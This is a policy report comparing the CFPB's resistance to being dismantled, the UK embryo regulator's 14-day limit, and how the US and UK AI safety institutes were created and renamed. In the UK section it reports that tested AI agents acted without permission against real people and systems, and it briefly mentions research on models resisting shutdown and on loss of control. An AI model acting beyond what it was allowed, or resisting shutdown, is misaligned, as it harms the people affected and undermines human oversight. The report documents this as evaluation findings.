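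The staff union sued, together with organisations that relied on the bureau's services. In March Judge Amy Berman Jackson found that the bureau's leaders had decided to shut it down, which only Congress could do. Her opinion, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025), opens with a post by Trump's adviser Elon Musk that read "CFPB RIP". Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, required the bureau to take back its workforce and resume its statutory duties. It specifically protected the complaint telephone line, website and database. The order, Jackson (2025), let managers halt work on a contract only after finding that the bureau did not need it for its statutory functions.

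In April an appeals panel loosened the order to allow dismissals consistent with those functions. The bureau promptly sent dismissal notices to more than 1,500 people, about 88% of its staff, according to the Washington Examiner's *Consumer watchdog agency begins sweeping layoffs and changes in operations*. In effect, its leaders were claiming that about 200 employees could do everything the law required. The panel then restored the ban on mass dismissals until it could decide the appeal.

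The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in August, by two votes to one. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Court Vacates Preliminary Injunction in NTEU v. CFPB* (2025) explains that claims about lost jobs had to go through a separate procedure for civil servants. The majority held that the other plaintiffs had not challenged any final decision that a court could review. Even an email telling staff to stay away and do no work was not a final decision, according to Government Executive (2025). The judges accepted that the administration had no power to close the bureau but did not think the plaintiffs had shown that it was trying to.

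This reasoning exposes a weakness in mandatory duties. If officials cancel contracts and send staff home without formally announcing that they are abandoning a duty, it may be hard to find a decision to challenge. But the ruling never took effect, because the panel delayed it and the full appeals court agreed in December 2025 to rehear the case. Jackson's injunction therefore remained in force.

Meanwhile, the administration tried to use the funding clause to cut off the bureau's money. Under the Act, that money comes from the Fed's "combined earnings". The Fed had been making losses since 2022, so government lawyers argued there were no earnings to transfer. In March 2026 a federal judge in California rejected this reading and ordered the bureau to keep requesting the money it needed for its statutory responsibilities, according to NCRC's *A Win for Consumers* (2026), a statement by one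 of the plaintiffs.

### The cut in the funding cap

After lawsuits over the bureau's funding failed, Congress cut the cap on that funding in July 2025 from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's expenses, as Orrick (2026) notes. This lowered the most the bureau could request from about $823 million a year to about $446 million. Republicans put the cut into a large budget bill using reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. They had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate's adviser on its rules found that this would need 60 votes. A percentage in a funding clause is easy to change through reconciliation because the change plainly affects the budget, whereas rewriting the bureau's duties would normally take 60 votes.

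The bureau then used the lower cap to justify further dismissals. In March 2026 it asked the court to let it shrink from 1,174 employees to 556, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). In the plan it filed, the CFPB called the reduction essential to a sustainable budget under the new cap. But by July its chief financial officer was telling the court that the bureau could afford its existing staff indefinitely, as long as spending grew no faster than labour costs generally. The cap makes it hard to rebuild the old workforce, but this evidence suggests that it did not require the bureau to halve its remaining staff.

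The appeals court refused to approve the plan and sent it back to Jackson. National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026) reports that in July both sides agreed to wait for the Senate to vote on Brian Johnson's nomination as director. If confirmed, Johnson could keep, change or withdraw the plan. If nobody is in the post by 3 January 2027, the parties must tell the court the next day whether the pause should continue. Vought's time as acting director ended in August, and Mark Paoletta replaced him. A Senate committee approved Johnson in September by 13 votes to 11, along party lines, according to Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026).

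### What the bureau still does

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates agencies for Congress, has published the fullest account of the bureau's work since 2025. Its December 2026 report, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The table combines GAO's findings with figures from the bureau's staffing plan and from Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (2026).

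| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,748 in January 2025 | 1,069 in July 2026 |
| Enforcement staff | 254 authorised posts | 137 filled; 50 under the 2026 plan |
| Yearly funding cap | About $823 million | About $446 million |
| New enforcement cases | About 29 a year, ranging from 8 to 56 | One between April 2025 and October 2026 |

The injunction stopped the bureau from dismissing most of its staff, but people still left. GAO counted 679 departures, all of them retirements or voluntary separations.

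The one new case was against Synapse, a technology company that could not account for between $60 million and $90 million of customers' deposits. It ended with a $1 fine, but a penalty of any size lets the bureau compensate victims from a fund of earlier fines. The bureau's decision to end 16 existing orders against companies is harder to defend. National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026) notes that most of those companies had already paid what they owed. But Popular Information found that Navy Federal Credit Union had refunded none of the $80.2 million in overdraft charges that the bureau had ordered it to return to military families and veterans.

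The bureau's leaders told GAO that the new priorities reduce the burden on business and keep the bureau within its authority. They say they now concentrate on fraud with identifiable victims. A change of priorities is lawful in itself, and every new director makes one. The duties below come from the same legislation or from lending laws that the bureau enforces, and all of them came under the same hostile leadership.

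| Duty or power | Wording | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint line, website and database | "Shall" | Running, under a court order |
| Requests for funding | Fed "shall" transfer what the director finds necessary | Continuing, under a court order |
| Examinations of mortgage companies, payday lenders and some other non-banks | "Shall", "on a periodic basis" | Law unchanged; far fewer examinations overall |
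| Referring patterns of lending discrimination to the Justice Department | "Shall", if the bureau has reason to believe one exists | No referrals in 2025 |
| Rules on collecting data about small-business loans | "Shall", with no deadline | Issued in 2023, since narrowed |
| Suing companies that break the law | "May" | Almost stopped |

The word "shall" had the most effect when it was attached to a task that a judge could describe in a sentence. A judge can tell whether a telephone line works without weighing priorities. Even with such tasks, the bureau kept some freedom over how well it did them. Money Talks News' *Trump’s CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions* (2026) describes new steps for people who complain, including verifying both an email address and a mobile number. GAO also asked how the bureau maintains and analyses the data in its altered complaint system, and got no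 answer. *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the bureau's general counsel called it a "non-existent issue".

The duty to refer discrimination cases failed in a different way. National Law Review's *CFPB Spent 2025 Reversing Fair Lending Efforts, Bureau Said in Annual Report* confirms that the duty still binds the bureau, but it applies only once the bureau has reason to believe that a lender is discriminating. An agency that examines fewer lenders and looks only for intentional racial discrimination will seldom have such a reason, so it can avoid making referrals without violating the duty.

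A friendly government can also neglect a mandatory duty for years. In 2010 Congress ordered the bureau to write a rule on small-business loans, and the bureau finished it thirteen years later, after campaigners had sued over the delay.

### Whether insulation helped

Supporters of the bureau's design can point to goals its opponents have not achieved. Vought planned to keep about 200 people, but in July 2026 the bureau still had more than a thousand. Its statute is almost intact apart from the removal clause and the cap. The delay matters because elections took place in the meantime. According to UA.News' *US senators vow to restore consumer protection*, four Democratic senators promised to restore the bureau after the November 2026 vote, and Warren, now a senator, may lead the Banking Committee from January. A bill to put the bureau's funding under yearly appropriations, which a House committee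 approved in September, is now unlikely to pass.

Most of the credit goes to the mandatory duties and the funding clause, since the removal clause had gone five years before the shutdown began. The same rules of lawmaking also make the damage hard to reverse, because raising the cap again requires an Act of Congress, which Trump can veto until he leaves office in January 2029.

The opposing view is that the protections provoked the attacks. A single director left no seats for the minority party, and funding from the Fed left the appropriations committees no role in the bureau's work. Republicans made both complaints in 2011. Both Supreme Court cases also challenged features that more conventional regulators lacked. On this view, a bipartisan commission with a yearly budget would have faced less opposition and had more support in Congress.

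The CPSC is a good test of that argument because it is such a commission, and its conventional design gave it little protection from Trump in 2025. The House had also come close to rejecting the CFPB before Congress agreed on its final structure. Much of the hostility was about what the bureau would do to lenders, and its insulation from political control probably added to the hostility without causing it.

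The bureau's lack of allies was a weakness. The bureau and its supporters say it has returned more than $21 billion to consumers, but people who receive a refund from a bank rarely organise to defend the agency that obtained it. Some businesses did come to depend on its rules. When the funding case reached the Supreme Court, trade associations for mortgage lenders, builders and estate agents warned that cancelling those rules could disrupt the housing market. But these groups wanted stable rules, which an agency can still provide with very few investigators.

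### The bureau as a model for an AI regulator

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* at the end of October 2026, recommends the bureau's design for AI. The paper is mostly about how courts should divide legal responsibility for harm among the people who build, deploy and use an AI system. But lawsuits take years, and Hilbert argues that they need support from a specialised public authority. Government institutes that test AI models cannot order a recall, and existing regulators with real powers each cover only part of the problem. He suggests a new body that would draw on "the FDA in mission logic and the CFPB in administrative design". The reference to the FDA means that the riskiest AI systems might need approval before sale, as medicines do.

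Hilbert does not say which parts of the CFPB's design he means, or discuss what has happened to it since 2025. If he means gathering scattered powers into one expert agency, the bureau is a reasonable precedent. It could examine payday lenders and mortgage companies that no federal agency had regularly inspected before. But Congress gave it the exclusive power to examine the largest banks under most consumer finance laws, so when the bureau retreated, no other federal regulator could simply take over that work.

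States could fill part of the gap left by the bureau. Dodd-Frank leaves stricter state consumer laws in force and lets state officials enforce its ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices against many companies. Money Talks News reports that states have stepped up enforcement and hired some of the bureau's former staff. GAO found that the bureau had withdrawn from joint examinations and enforcement with states, so they are doing this without much federal help. An AI law that created a single federal authority and displaced state law would lack this backup.

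If Hilbert's advice refers to the bureau's insulation from political control, it needs more qualification. Congress can no longer protect a single director from dismissal. It can still fund an AI regulator outside the yearly budget, but the law should set the amount by formula rather than let the regulator's head request it. Even then, a simple majority could lower the amount. Specific duties have the best record. A judge could do very little to enforce a duty to "seek to" make AI safe. A law might instead, for example, require the regulator to test every model above a set threshold and publish the results within 90 days, and give named groups the right to sue if it does not.

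The FDA half of the recommendation may do more for durability than the CFPB half. Lenders can keep selling loans when the CFPB stops working, but a product that needs approval before sale stays off the market until the regulator acts, so companies have a reason to want the regulator staffed and working. They would also have a strong reason to lobby for weaker approval standards, and a hostile head could approve everything. But the head would have to sign each approval, which would give opponents the kind of final decision that the appeals panel could not find in the CFPB case.

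## The UK fertility and embryo regulator: a law prepared over eight years

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses all research on human embryos in the UK, as well as clinics that offer in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory. The government started work on the HFEA's founding law in 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born, and Parliament passed it in 1990. The law's best-known clause bans researchers from keeping an embryo for more than 14 days. This safety duty is unusual because it protects embryos rather than people who might have an accident, but it shows how a precise limit on a new technology has fared over 36 years.

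### The Warnock Committee

In July 1982 ministers asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into the new techniques and recommend "policies and safeguards", according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. Her committee of 16 included doctors, lawyers, a social worker and a theologian, but only one embryo scientist, Anne McLaren. It took evidence from about 300 expert individuals and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public, according to Cavaliere's *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (2017). The committee never published this evidence or explained how it had affected the recommendations.

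The members could not agree on when a human life begins. *The beginning of becoming a human* describes how they turned to the more practical question of how late in its development people could justifiably destroy an embryo. They settled on 14 days. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about day 15. Until then the embryo can split into twins, so it is hard to call it a single individual.

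Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, trace the 14-day limit to an American government ethics board that proposed it in 1979. Embryos were so hard to keep alive then that 14 days seemed more than enough. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested a later limit of 17 days, when the nervous system starts to develop.

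The committee reported in July 1984. It recommended a statutory licensing authority and a criminal penalty for breaking the 14-day limit. Three members opposed all embryo research, and four more opposed creating embryos specially for it, so the committee supported that practice by only nine votes to seven.

### From the report to the Act

The government invited comments until the end of 1984 and told the House of Lords that it did not expect consensus (Hansard, 1984). Opponents of research organised quickly. In one petition that November, residents of Margate and nearby towns welcomed the committee's view that legislation should settle the embryo's status (Hansard, 1984). Supporters and opponents of research both wanted a statute but disagreed about what it should say.

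In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell, a veteran right-wing MP, that would have banned embryo research. More than half of all MPs were absent, and opponents later used parliamentary procedure to delay the bill until its time ran out. Even so, if the government had legislated that year, Parliament might well have banned the research.

Supporters of embryo research used the delay well. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College set up a voluntary authority that inspected laboratories and applied the 14-day limit, so by 1990 MPs could see how licensing worked. Scientists and patients formed a campaign group, Progress. The government consulted again in 1986, published its plans in 1987 and introduced a bill in 1989 with two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and the other allowing it under licence. Days before the decisive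 Commons vote, a team led by the fertility doctor Robert Winston reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited disease. In a free vote in April 1990, MPs chose to allow research by 364 to 193.

The people who wanted to protect embryos from fertilisation onwards lost, but they obtained a time limit and criminal penalties. Doctors and researchers may not chair the HFEA or make up a majority of its members.

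### Limits in the Act and limits left to the regulator

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bans creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body without a licence. No licence can authorise "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak", which the Act treats as appearing by the end of 14 days. Breaking this limit carries up to ten years in prison. Parliament left many other matters to ministers and the HFEA.

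| Where the rule is | Who can change it | Example | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament, by passing another Act | 14-day limit | Length unchanged |
| Regulations | Ministers, with a vote in each House | Permitted purposes of research | Widened in 2001 |
| Code of practice | HFEA, with a minister's approval | Guidance on running a clinic | Frequent |
| Licence | HFEA | Permission for one research project | Decided case by case |

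The eighth edition of the HFEA's *Code of Practice* (2009) lists eight revisions between 2010 and 2015. The HFEA can consider a breach of the code when it decides whether to renew or withdraw a licence, though a breach is not in itself a crime.

### Techniques the Act had not foreseen

The 1990 Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and it prohibited cloning by replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell. In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep by a different method, which involved no fertilisation. They placed the nucleus of an adult cell in an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. In November 2001 the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, persuaded the High Court that the Act did not cover embryos made this way, which meant that anyone could have made one, or placed it in a woman, without a licence.

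Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks. An appeal court then reversed the ruling, and in 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed that the Act did cover these embryos. The judges reasoned that Parliament had wanted to regulate all human embryos outside the body and had never imagined one made without fertilisation. A court that read the Act more literally could have left these embryos outside it.

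A second case tested the HFEA's discretion. The HFEA had let a clinic select an embryo whose tissue would match that of a sick brother, so that the baby's cells could treat him. A campaign group argued that the HFEA could not license such a choice and won in the High Court, but the House of Lords sided with the HFEA in 2005.

By then a wider revision was under way. In 2005 a Commons committee published proposals that only half of its ten members supported. The other half complained of "an extreme libertarian approach from the start" (quoted in Horsey, *UK committee split over reproductive technology report*). In 2007 the government published a draft *Human Tissue and Embryos Bill*, which would have merged the HFEA with the regulator of human tissue. The government dropped the merger after a parliamentary committee objected.

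The resulting Act of 2008 broadened the definition of an embryo and allowed research on embryos that combine human and animal material, subject to the same 14-day limit. Parliament also had to change when the 14 days start, because the 1990 Act counted them from the mixing of egg and sperm, which never happens in cloning. Under the current text, *Activities governed by the Act*, they start on the day "the process of creating the embryo began".

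The 2008 Act also let ministers permit treatments that prevent a mother from passing on disease through her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Ministers did so in 2015 with a vote in each House of Parliament. The HFEA must still approve each patient separately, and its *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 19 November 2025* (2025) report a rise in applications after researchers published their results. The HFEA did not need a new law to consider a London scientist's 2015 application to edit the genes of embryos for research, as *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing debate* explains.

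### The plan to abolish the regulator

In July 2010 a new coalition government, looking for savings, proposed to close the HFEA. The Care Quality Commission, England's general health inspectorate, would take over supervising clinics, and a new body would oversee research. A 2011 Act let ministers transfer the HFEA's functions by order after consulting the public.

Most people who responded to the 2012 consultation opposed transferring the HFEA's functions to the Care Quality Commission. They feared that the HFEA's expertise would be lost inside a much larger body, and the commission was under heavy criticism for missing abuse and poor care elsewhere. Clinics' fees also paid most of the HFEA's costs, so the government would have saved little. In January 2013 ministers dropped the plan and ordered a review of the HFEA's efficiency instead. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Framework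 agreement between DHSC and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026) covers the department's relationship with the HFEA until 2029.

Closing the HFEA would have left the 14-day limit in force, because the limit is in the Act and applies whoever issues the licences. Enforcement might still have suffered if the new inspectors knew less about embryos. The UK's AI institute has no statute, so closing it would leave no such limit in place.

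### Reform proposals in 2026

Despite eight years of preparation, the 1990 Act left gaps that now give the HFEA more trouble than the rules it contains. The Act covers embryos at length but, according to the HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, does not specifically mention protecting patients. Patient groups in the 1980s had campaigned mainly to keep research legal, and few people foresaw a large commercial market. Patients now pay privately for 73% of treatment. The HFEA can suspend or withdraw a clinic's licence but cannot fine it, and it has no authority over online companies that arrange treatment elsewhere, such as Apricity, which closed suddenly in December 2024.

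The HFEA wants Parliament to make patient protection an explicit principle, bring online services under regulation and allow fines. The briefing does not include the 14-day limit among these priorities, but the HFEA has separately recommended extending it. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the 1980s campaign, says the proposed new limit is 28 days.

In the Lords debate in June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), Winston called the HFEA "no longer fit for purpose" and argued that IVF no longer needed a special regulator. Ruth Deech, who once chaired the HFEA, defended the HFEA but asked for reform, including a power to extend the 14-day limit by regulation. The minister replied that the government had no time to reform the Act in the current session of Parliament.

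The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, is reviewing the limit and planned to report in autumn 2026. It has held a citizens' summit of more than 100 people. In early December its *Public dialogue* page still presented the limit's future as an open question, and the limit remained in the law and in use.

### Why the limit has lasted

The same Act contained other precise limits that did not last. In 1990 Parliament let clinics store frozen embryos for up to five years, and eggs and sperm for up to ten. By 1996 the five years were running out for the first embryos, and ministers used regulations to let many patients keep their embryos for ten. Clinics destroyed thousands of others, mostly because they could not reach the couples. In 2021 the government announced renewable ten-year storage periods, up to 55 years in total, after a consultation that drew 1,222 responses,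 according to Parallel Parliament (2021). Parliament passed the change the following year.

The storage limits affected patients almost immediately, but the 14-day limit barely affected researchers for 26 years. Few could keep an embryo alive for much more than a week until 2016, when two teams reached 12 or 13 days. The limit probably lasted until then mainly because it restricted so little research. That reason doesn't apply to the ten years since, when, the Nuffield Council notes, laboratories have destroyed embryos at 14 days because of the law and not because the embryos would have died.

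Since 2016 the risks of reopening the Act have helped keep the limit in place. Deech warned the Lords that legislators might "pile in with restrictions", while opponents of research fear that any change would lengthen the limit. British governments can usually repeal what their predecessors passed, but the parties normally let MPs vote freely on questions of conscience, so ministers cannot count on their majority. Attempting to extend the limit would take up parliamentary time and might fail, and an extension would directly benefit fewer people than longer storage.

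Because the Act states a number, the HFEA also cannot quietly and gradually weaken the limit through interpretation, as a regulator can with a phrase like "adequate protection" in US nuclear law. It cannot treat 20 days as meeting a 14-day limit. Warnock later said she had wanted a number of days because everyone can count to 14.

The years of drafting increased the number of people who would vote for a law that allowed embryo research. They did not change the 14-day limit on that research, which was the same in 1979, 1984 and 1990. The limit was first proposed in the United States, which never passed a comparable federal law. Disagreement remained in the UK, where almost half of Warnock's committee dissented on creating embryos for research and more than a third of the MPs who voted in 1990 wanted a ban. But opponents got a fair hearing and a limit that they now have reason to defend.

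### When a number outlives its reasons

Critics argue that the law now protects a 14-day limit chosen partly because nobody at the time could grow an embryo in the lab for that long. Whether the original reasons for the limit still hold depends on which one matters. If the aim was to stop before an embryo becomes an individual, day 15 is as significant as it was in 1984. There is more room to extend the limit if the aim was to avoid causing pain, because a 28-day embryo has only the beginnings of a nervous system. The science-writing essay *Why our current embryo experimentation laws are like a medical school toilet* takes the second view and describes 14 days as a cautious margin before nerve cells develop.

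An unnecessary limit can hold back useful research. Scientists know little about the weeks after day 14 of embryo development, when some miscarriages and birth defects begin. The Progress Educational Trust says the rule also discourages projects that would approach the limit without breaking it.

Defenders of the 14-day limit can reply that Warnock's committee also wanted to reassure the public with a clear line, and that the limit still does this. If Parliament moves the line as soon as scientists reach it, people may reasonably expect it to move again at 28 days. Other countries have also treated 14 days as a settled compromise. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* found some version of the limit in almost every country that specifically permits embryo research. In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, but the new law keeps the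 14-day limit, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

Deech's proposal would make the limit easier to update, because ministers could extend it with one vote in each House and members could not add unrelated restrictions, as they can to a bill. But the same power would remove much of the protection the limit has had since 1990. Right To Life UK, an anti-abortion group, objected when the HFEA argued in its 2023 consultation for taking the limit out of the Act. Parliament could reduce the risk by setting a new maximum in the Act and letting ministers use regulations to change the limit only below that maximum.

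The UK's existing rules do not cover embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells to imitate early development. Changing the 14-day limit would not solve this, and the Nuffield Council recommends separate rules for them. The computing thresholds in AI laws can also go out of date, probably much sooner than the 14-day limit did, because companies were already training models near those thresholds when legislators chose them.

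## The US and UK AI safety institutes: bodies created without a statute

The British government spent eight years preparing the law that created the HFEA. In 2023 it turned an idea for an expert team on AI into an AI Safety Institute in about six months, and the United States announced its own institute in the same week. Neither country passed a law, so officials could start testing AI models quickly, but later governments could rewrite the institutes' aims just as quickly.

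### How the American institute began

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Two days later, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for an international summit on AI safety, her department announced the US AI Safety Institute as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency. By the next day, NIST (2023) was inviting outside organisations to join a research consortium attached to the institute.

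Most of the institute's work came from the order. It required NIST to write guidelines for evaluating AI models and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. NIST also had to help develop standards and provide places to test models. It described this work as a voluntary resource for AI developers.

The order did require any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report to the government, including on the results of safety tests. Biden could impose this without Congress because the Defense Production Act of 1950 already let presidents demand information from industry. A different part of the Commerce Department was responsible for collecting the reports.

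Officials in the White House and the department wrote the founding text. The leading AI companies had already negotiated voluntary safety commitments with the White House that July. Congress never voted on the institute's purposes, so the institute had no law of its own to define its work. Congress did provide $10 million to set it up, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*.

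In February 2024 Raimondo named the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on AI policy at the White House. The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August, and by the end of the year it had tested a new model from each company jointly with its British counterpart.

On 20 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the institute announced a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories. The taskforce gave the institute allies in departments that a new administration was unlikely to ignore, whether or not its founders intended this.

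### The order's revocation and the new name

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and the companies' duty to report ended with it. The institute survived because the department had created it by its own announcement, and because earlier laws let NIST study AI and develop voluntary standards. But it no longer had the order it was founded to support. Kelly left in February. In March NIST sent members of the consortium a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias".

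In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table compares the original announcement (Department of Commerce, 2023) with the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Role | To lead government efforts on "AI safety and trust" | "Industry's primary point of contact" in government |
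| What it studies | "The most advanced AI models" | "Commercial AI systems" |
| Standards | For "safety, security, and testing" | Voluntary, with guidelines to improve "security" |
| Risks | "Emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned |
| Partners | Academia, industry, government and civil society | AI developers and evaluators, and other federal agencies |
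| Other countries | "Align and coordinate" with allies' institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |
| Rivals' AI systems | Not mentioned | Assess their capabilities and look for hidden backdoors |

The 2025 statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. The change from "emerging" to "demonstrable" risks could matter more in practice. Someone who wanted to study whether future models might resist shutdown could cite the 2023 wording, but under the new wording would first have to show that the risk was real. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists algorithmic discrimination and privacy protection among the institute's original subjects, but the new list of tasks includes neither.

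Lutnick also gave the centre a promotional role. It is to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. This is a mild form of the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate. The conflict is smaller because the centre does not license anything, but its test results could still embarrass the industry it is supposed to help.

Neither text contained a safety duty. The 2023 announcement described what the institute would do, and Lutnick replaced that description with another. He did not need a vote in Congress or a public consultation.

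At the time, several observers thought little had changed in practice. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the main role as "more or less the same". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the "core mission", which he credited to bipartisan support (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He thought the challenge would be to give the centre enough money and authority.

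### What continued and what stopped

For almost a year, events mostly supported that view. The centre renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and on 5 May 2026 announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do without them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

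| Function in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Continuing, with five companies instead of two |
| TRAINS taskforce | Grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026 |
| Voluntary guidance | Continuing, with more emphasis on security |
| Work with allies' institutes | No longer among the listed tasks |
| Content authentication, discrimination and privacy | No longer among the listed tasks |
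| Public reports on particular models | Stopped by August 2026 |

NIST also announced a new research consortium. The one it set up in 2023 was meant to make AI safer and more trustworthy. NIST says the new one will focus on innovation and adoption, although its six groups still work on measuring and evaluating AI.

The centre's position has weakened since the spring. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent head, and its budget was $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Congress provided the same amount in 2024, when the institute had agreements with two companies.

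According to the same report, the centre stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular AI systems performed. Members of Congress began asking why in August. The centre still publishes some material, since NIST has issued its guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing models. But the public can't learn from general advice to developers whether a particular model failed a test.

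The White House has also become more involved in the centre's work. In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that might hurt the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

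By then the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies in late September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The statement of purpose on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is the one from 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI". Trump could rename the centre with an instruction, but he needs Congress to change the wording of a statute. The order applies only to documents that are not statutes, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, and it asks for a proposal that Congress could use to change the legal definition.

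### The British institute

The UK institute began as a taskforce, which the Conservative government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. Ministers chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it, and he reported to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. On 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak launched the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute. Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Parliament did not vote on the institute's creation, and the government held no formal public consultation.

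Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave questions of free speech alone. The American institute went through a similar-sounding change four months later, but the British one kept more of its original work. For example, it still studies whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for research on keeping such systems under human control.

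The UK institute also has much more money. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies around $80 million a year for the UK. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It has published its findings and software that other organisations use to test models. In July 2026 it reported that AI agents had acted without permission against real people and computer systems during its tests. It recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs.

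Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a separate public body. The government has not introduced that bill. In October 2025 a witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the consultation had reportedly slipped into the following year. The witness also expected the bill to be too narrow to do much about systems such as ChatGPT.

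When members of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister mentioned a bill to make regulation support economic growth and praised the institute's work (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A respected institute may reduce the pressure for a law, because ministers can point to it when asked what they are doing. In September, speakers at an event in Parliament were still asking for the institute to be given a statutory footing (Figueiredo, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, 2026).

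A week later, on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that the UK needed an AI bill to protect human rights, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The committee had questioned Google, Microsoft, Meta and the minister for AI. The government missed its deadline to reply and has made no commitments, Privacy International notes. At least 13 British regulators deal with AI, but none exclusively, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

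The institute therefore still depends on ministers for its existence and on companies for access to their models. A company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating, and no law would require it to continue. Giving the institute power over companies might make them less willing to hand over unreleased models with the safeguards removed, although they would have less choice if the same law required them to do so.

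### South Korea's institute has a place in the law

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, inside a government-funded research centre. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, and the Act took effect in January 2026.

Under Article 12, the science minister "may" operate the institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI and to maintain trust in the technology. The institute must define and analyse risks, and study safety policy, evaluation methods, safety technology and standards. It also cooperates with other countries and helps to carry out Article 32, which requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks.

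A Korean minister could close the institute, because the statute uses the word "may", and could also underfund it. But while the institute operates, only a vote in the National Assembly could remove the protection of life from its aims or research on evaluation from its tasks. In the United States, Lutnick made changes of this kind through a press release.

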